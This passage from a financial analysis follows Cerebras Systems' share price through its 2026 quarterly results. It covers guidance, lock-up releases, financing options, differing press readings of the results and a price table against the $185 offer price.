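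Feldman said in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options, according to Wheatley. The fall in the share price has made one option, selling new shares, less attractive. To raise $1 billion, Cerebras would have to sell 9.5 million shares at the closing price on 4 December, compared with 5.4 million at the offer price, giving new investors a much larger part of the company for the same money.

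### Why good sales did not help the shares in June and August

The stock had lost much of its early gain before the first report. *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (Kansal, 2026) reported on 18 June that the stock was 31% below its high since the IPO. If that high was the $385 reached on the first day, the price was about $266, still 44% above the offer price.

In June, Cerebras forecast core revenue of $855 million to $865 million for 2026, above the $824.8 million analysts had expected. But for the next three months, it expected core revenue to barely grow, from $191.3 million to about $194 million, and core gross margin to drop to between 36% and 38%. It expected core operating margin to fall from about –2% to around –31%.

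Reports also disagreed about the results. Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* (2026) called them an earnings miss, while Dina wrote that both revenue and the net loss were better than expected. The reported loss of 22 cents a share looks bad partly because the calculation used 63 million common shares, from before the IPO converted the preferred shares into common ones. Spread over the roughly 215 million shares that existed after the sale, the same $14 million loss would have been about 7 cents a share.

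By 12 August the shares had recovered to 41% above the offer price, so expectations were high again. Cerebras reported results that day that beat its own forecasts for revenue, margins and operating loss. Yet the stock fell more than 18% before the market opened the next morning, and nearly 20% according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*. This left it at around $210, about 13% above the offer price but a third below the first day's close.

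Reuters attributed the fall in the share price to missed estimates, whereas SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) considered the results sound. The difference probably depends on whether one compares the forecasts with reported revenue of $180.1 million or core revenue of $209.9 million. Reported hardware sales also fell, which was awkward for a company that investors had valued as a challenger to Nvidia.

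The new forecast gave investors a better reason to worry. Cerebras expected core revenue of only $214 million to $216 million in the third quarter, so it would need about $269 million in the fourth to reach its target for the year. Most of the growth again depended on sites that had not yet opened. Analysts at Morgan Stanley, which had led the IPO, wrote that "execution remains the key debate".

Both reports also triggered the release of more shares from the lock-up, and some holders may have sold because they were now allowed to, regardless of what they thought of the results.

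### The autumn fall and the November recovery

The stock's largest fall came between reports, from around $210 after the August results to about $98 at the close on 12 November, 47.2% below the offer price. The end of the lock-up probably contributed, but AI shares were also weak, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that week.

Cerebras published its third-quarter results after trading ended on 12 November, and the shares rose by about 17% the next day. The new forecast is the most likely reason, though Cerebras also announced the Microsoft deal that evening. Cerebras expected fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, while analysts had forecast $271.2 million. It raised its full-year forecast by $65 million, of which about $49 million came from the fourth quarter and the rest from the better third-quarter result.

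The forecast suggested that the delayed sites were about to start generating revenue. Core revenue had grown by about 10% in each of the previous two quarters, and Cerebras was predicting growth of almost 40% in a single quarter. The forecast also depends on about a third of the year's core revenue coming in the last quarter, so another late building could still cause Cerebras to miss it.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Against the $185 offer price | Against the first day's close |
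|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | +68% | – |
| 12 August, before the results | About $261 | +41% | –16% |
| 13 August, after the results | About $210 | +13% | –33% |
| 12 November, before the results | About $98 | –47% | –69% |
| 13 November, after the results | About $114 | –38% | –63% |
| 4 December, close | $105.36 | –43% | –66% |

The shares rose to about $128 by 3 December, then fell again on the report of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. At $105.36, they were only 8% higher than just before the November results. Opening data centres on time would do little to settle doubts about whether OpenAI can pay for them.
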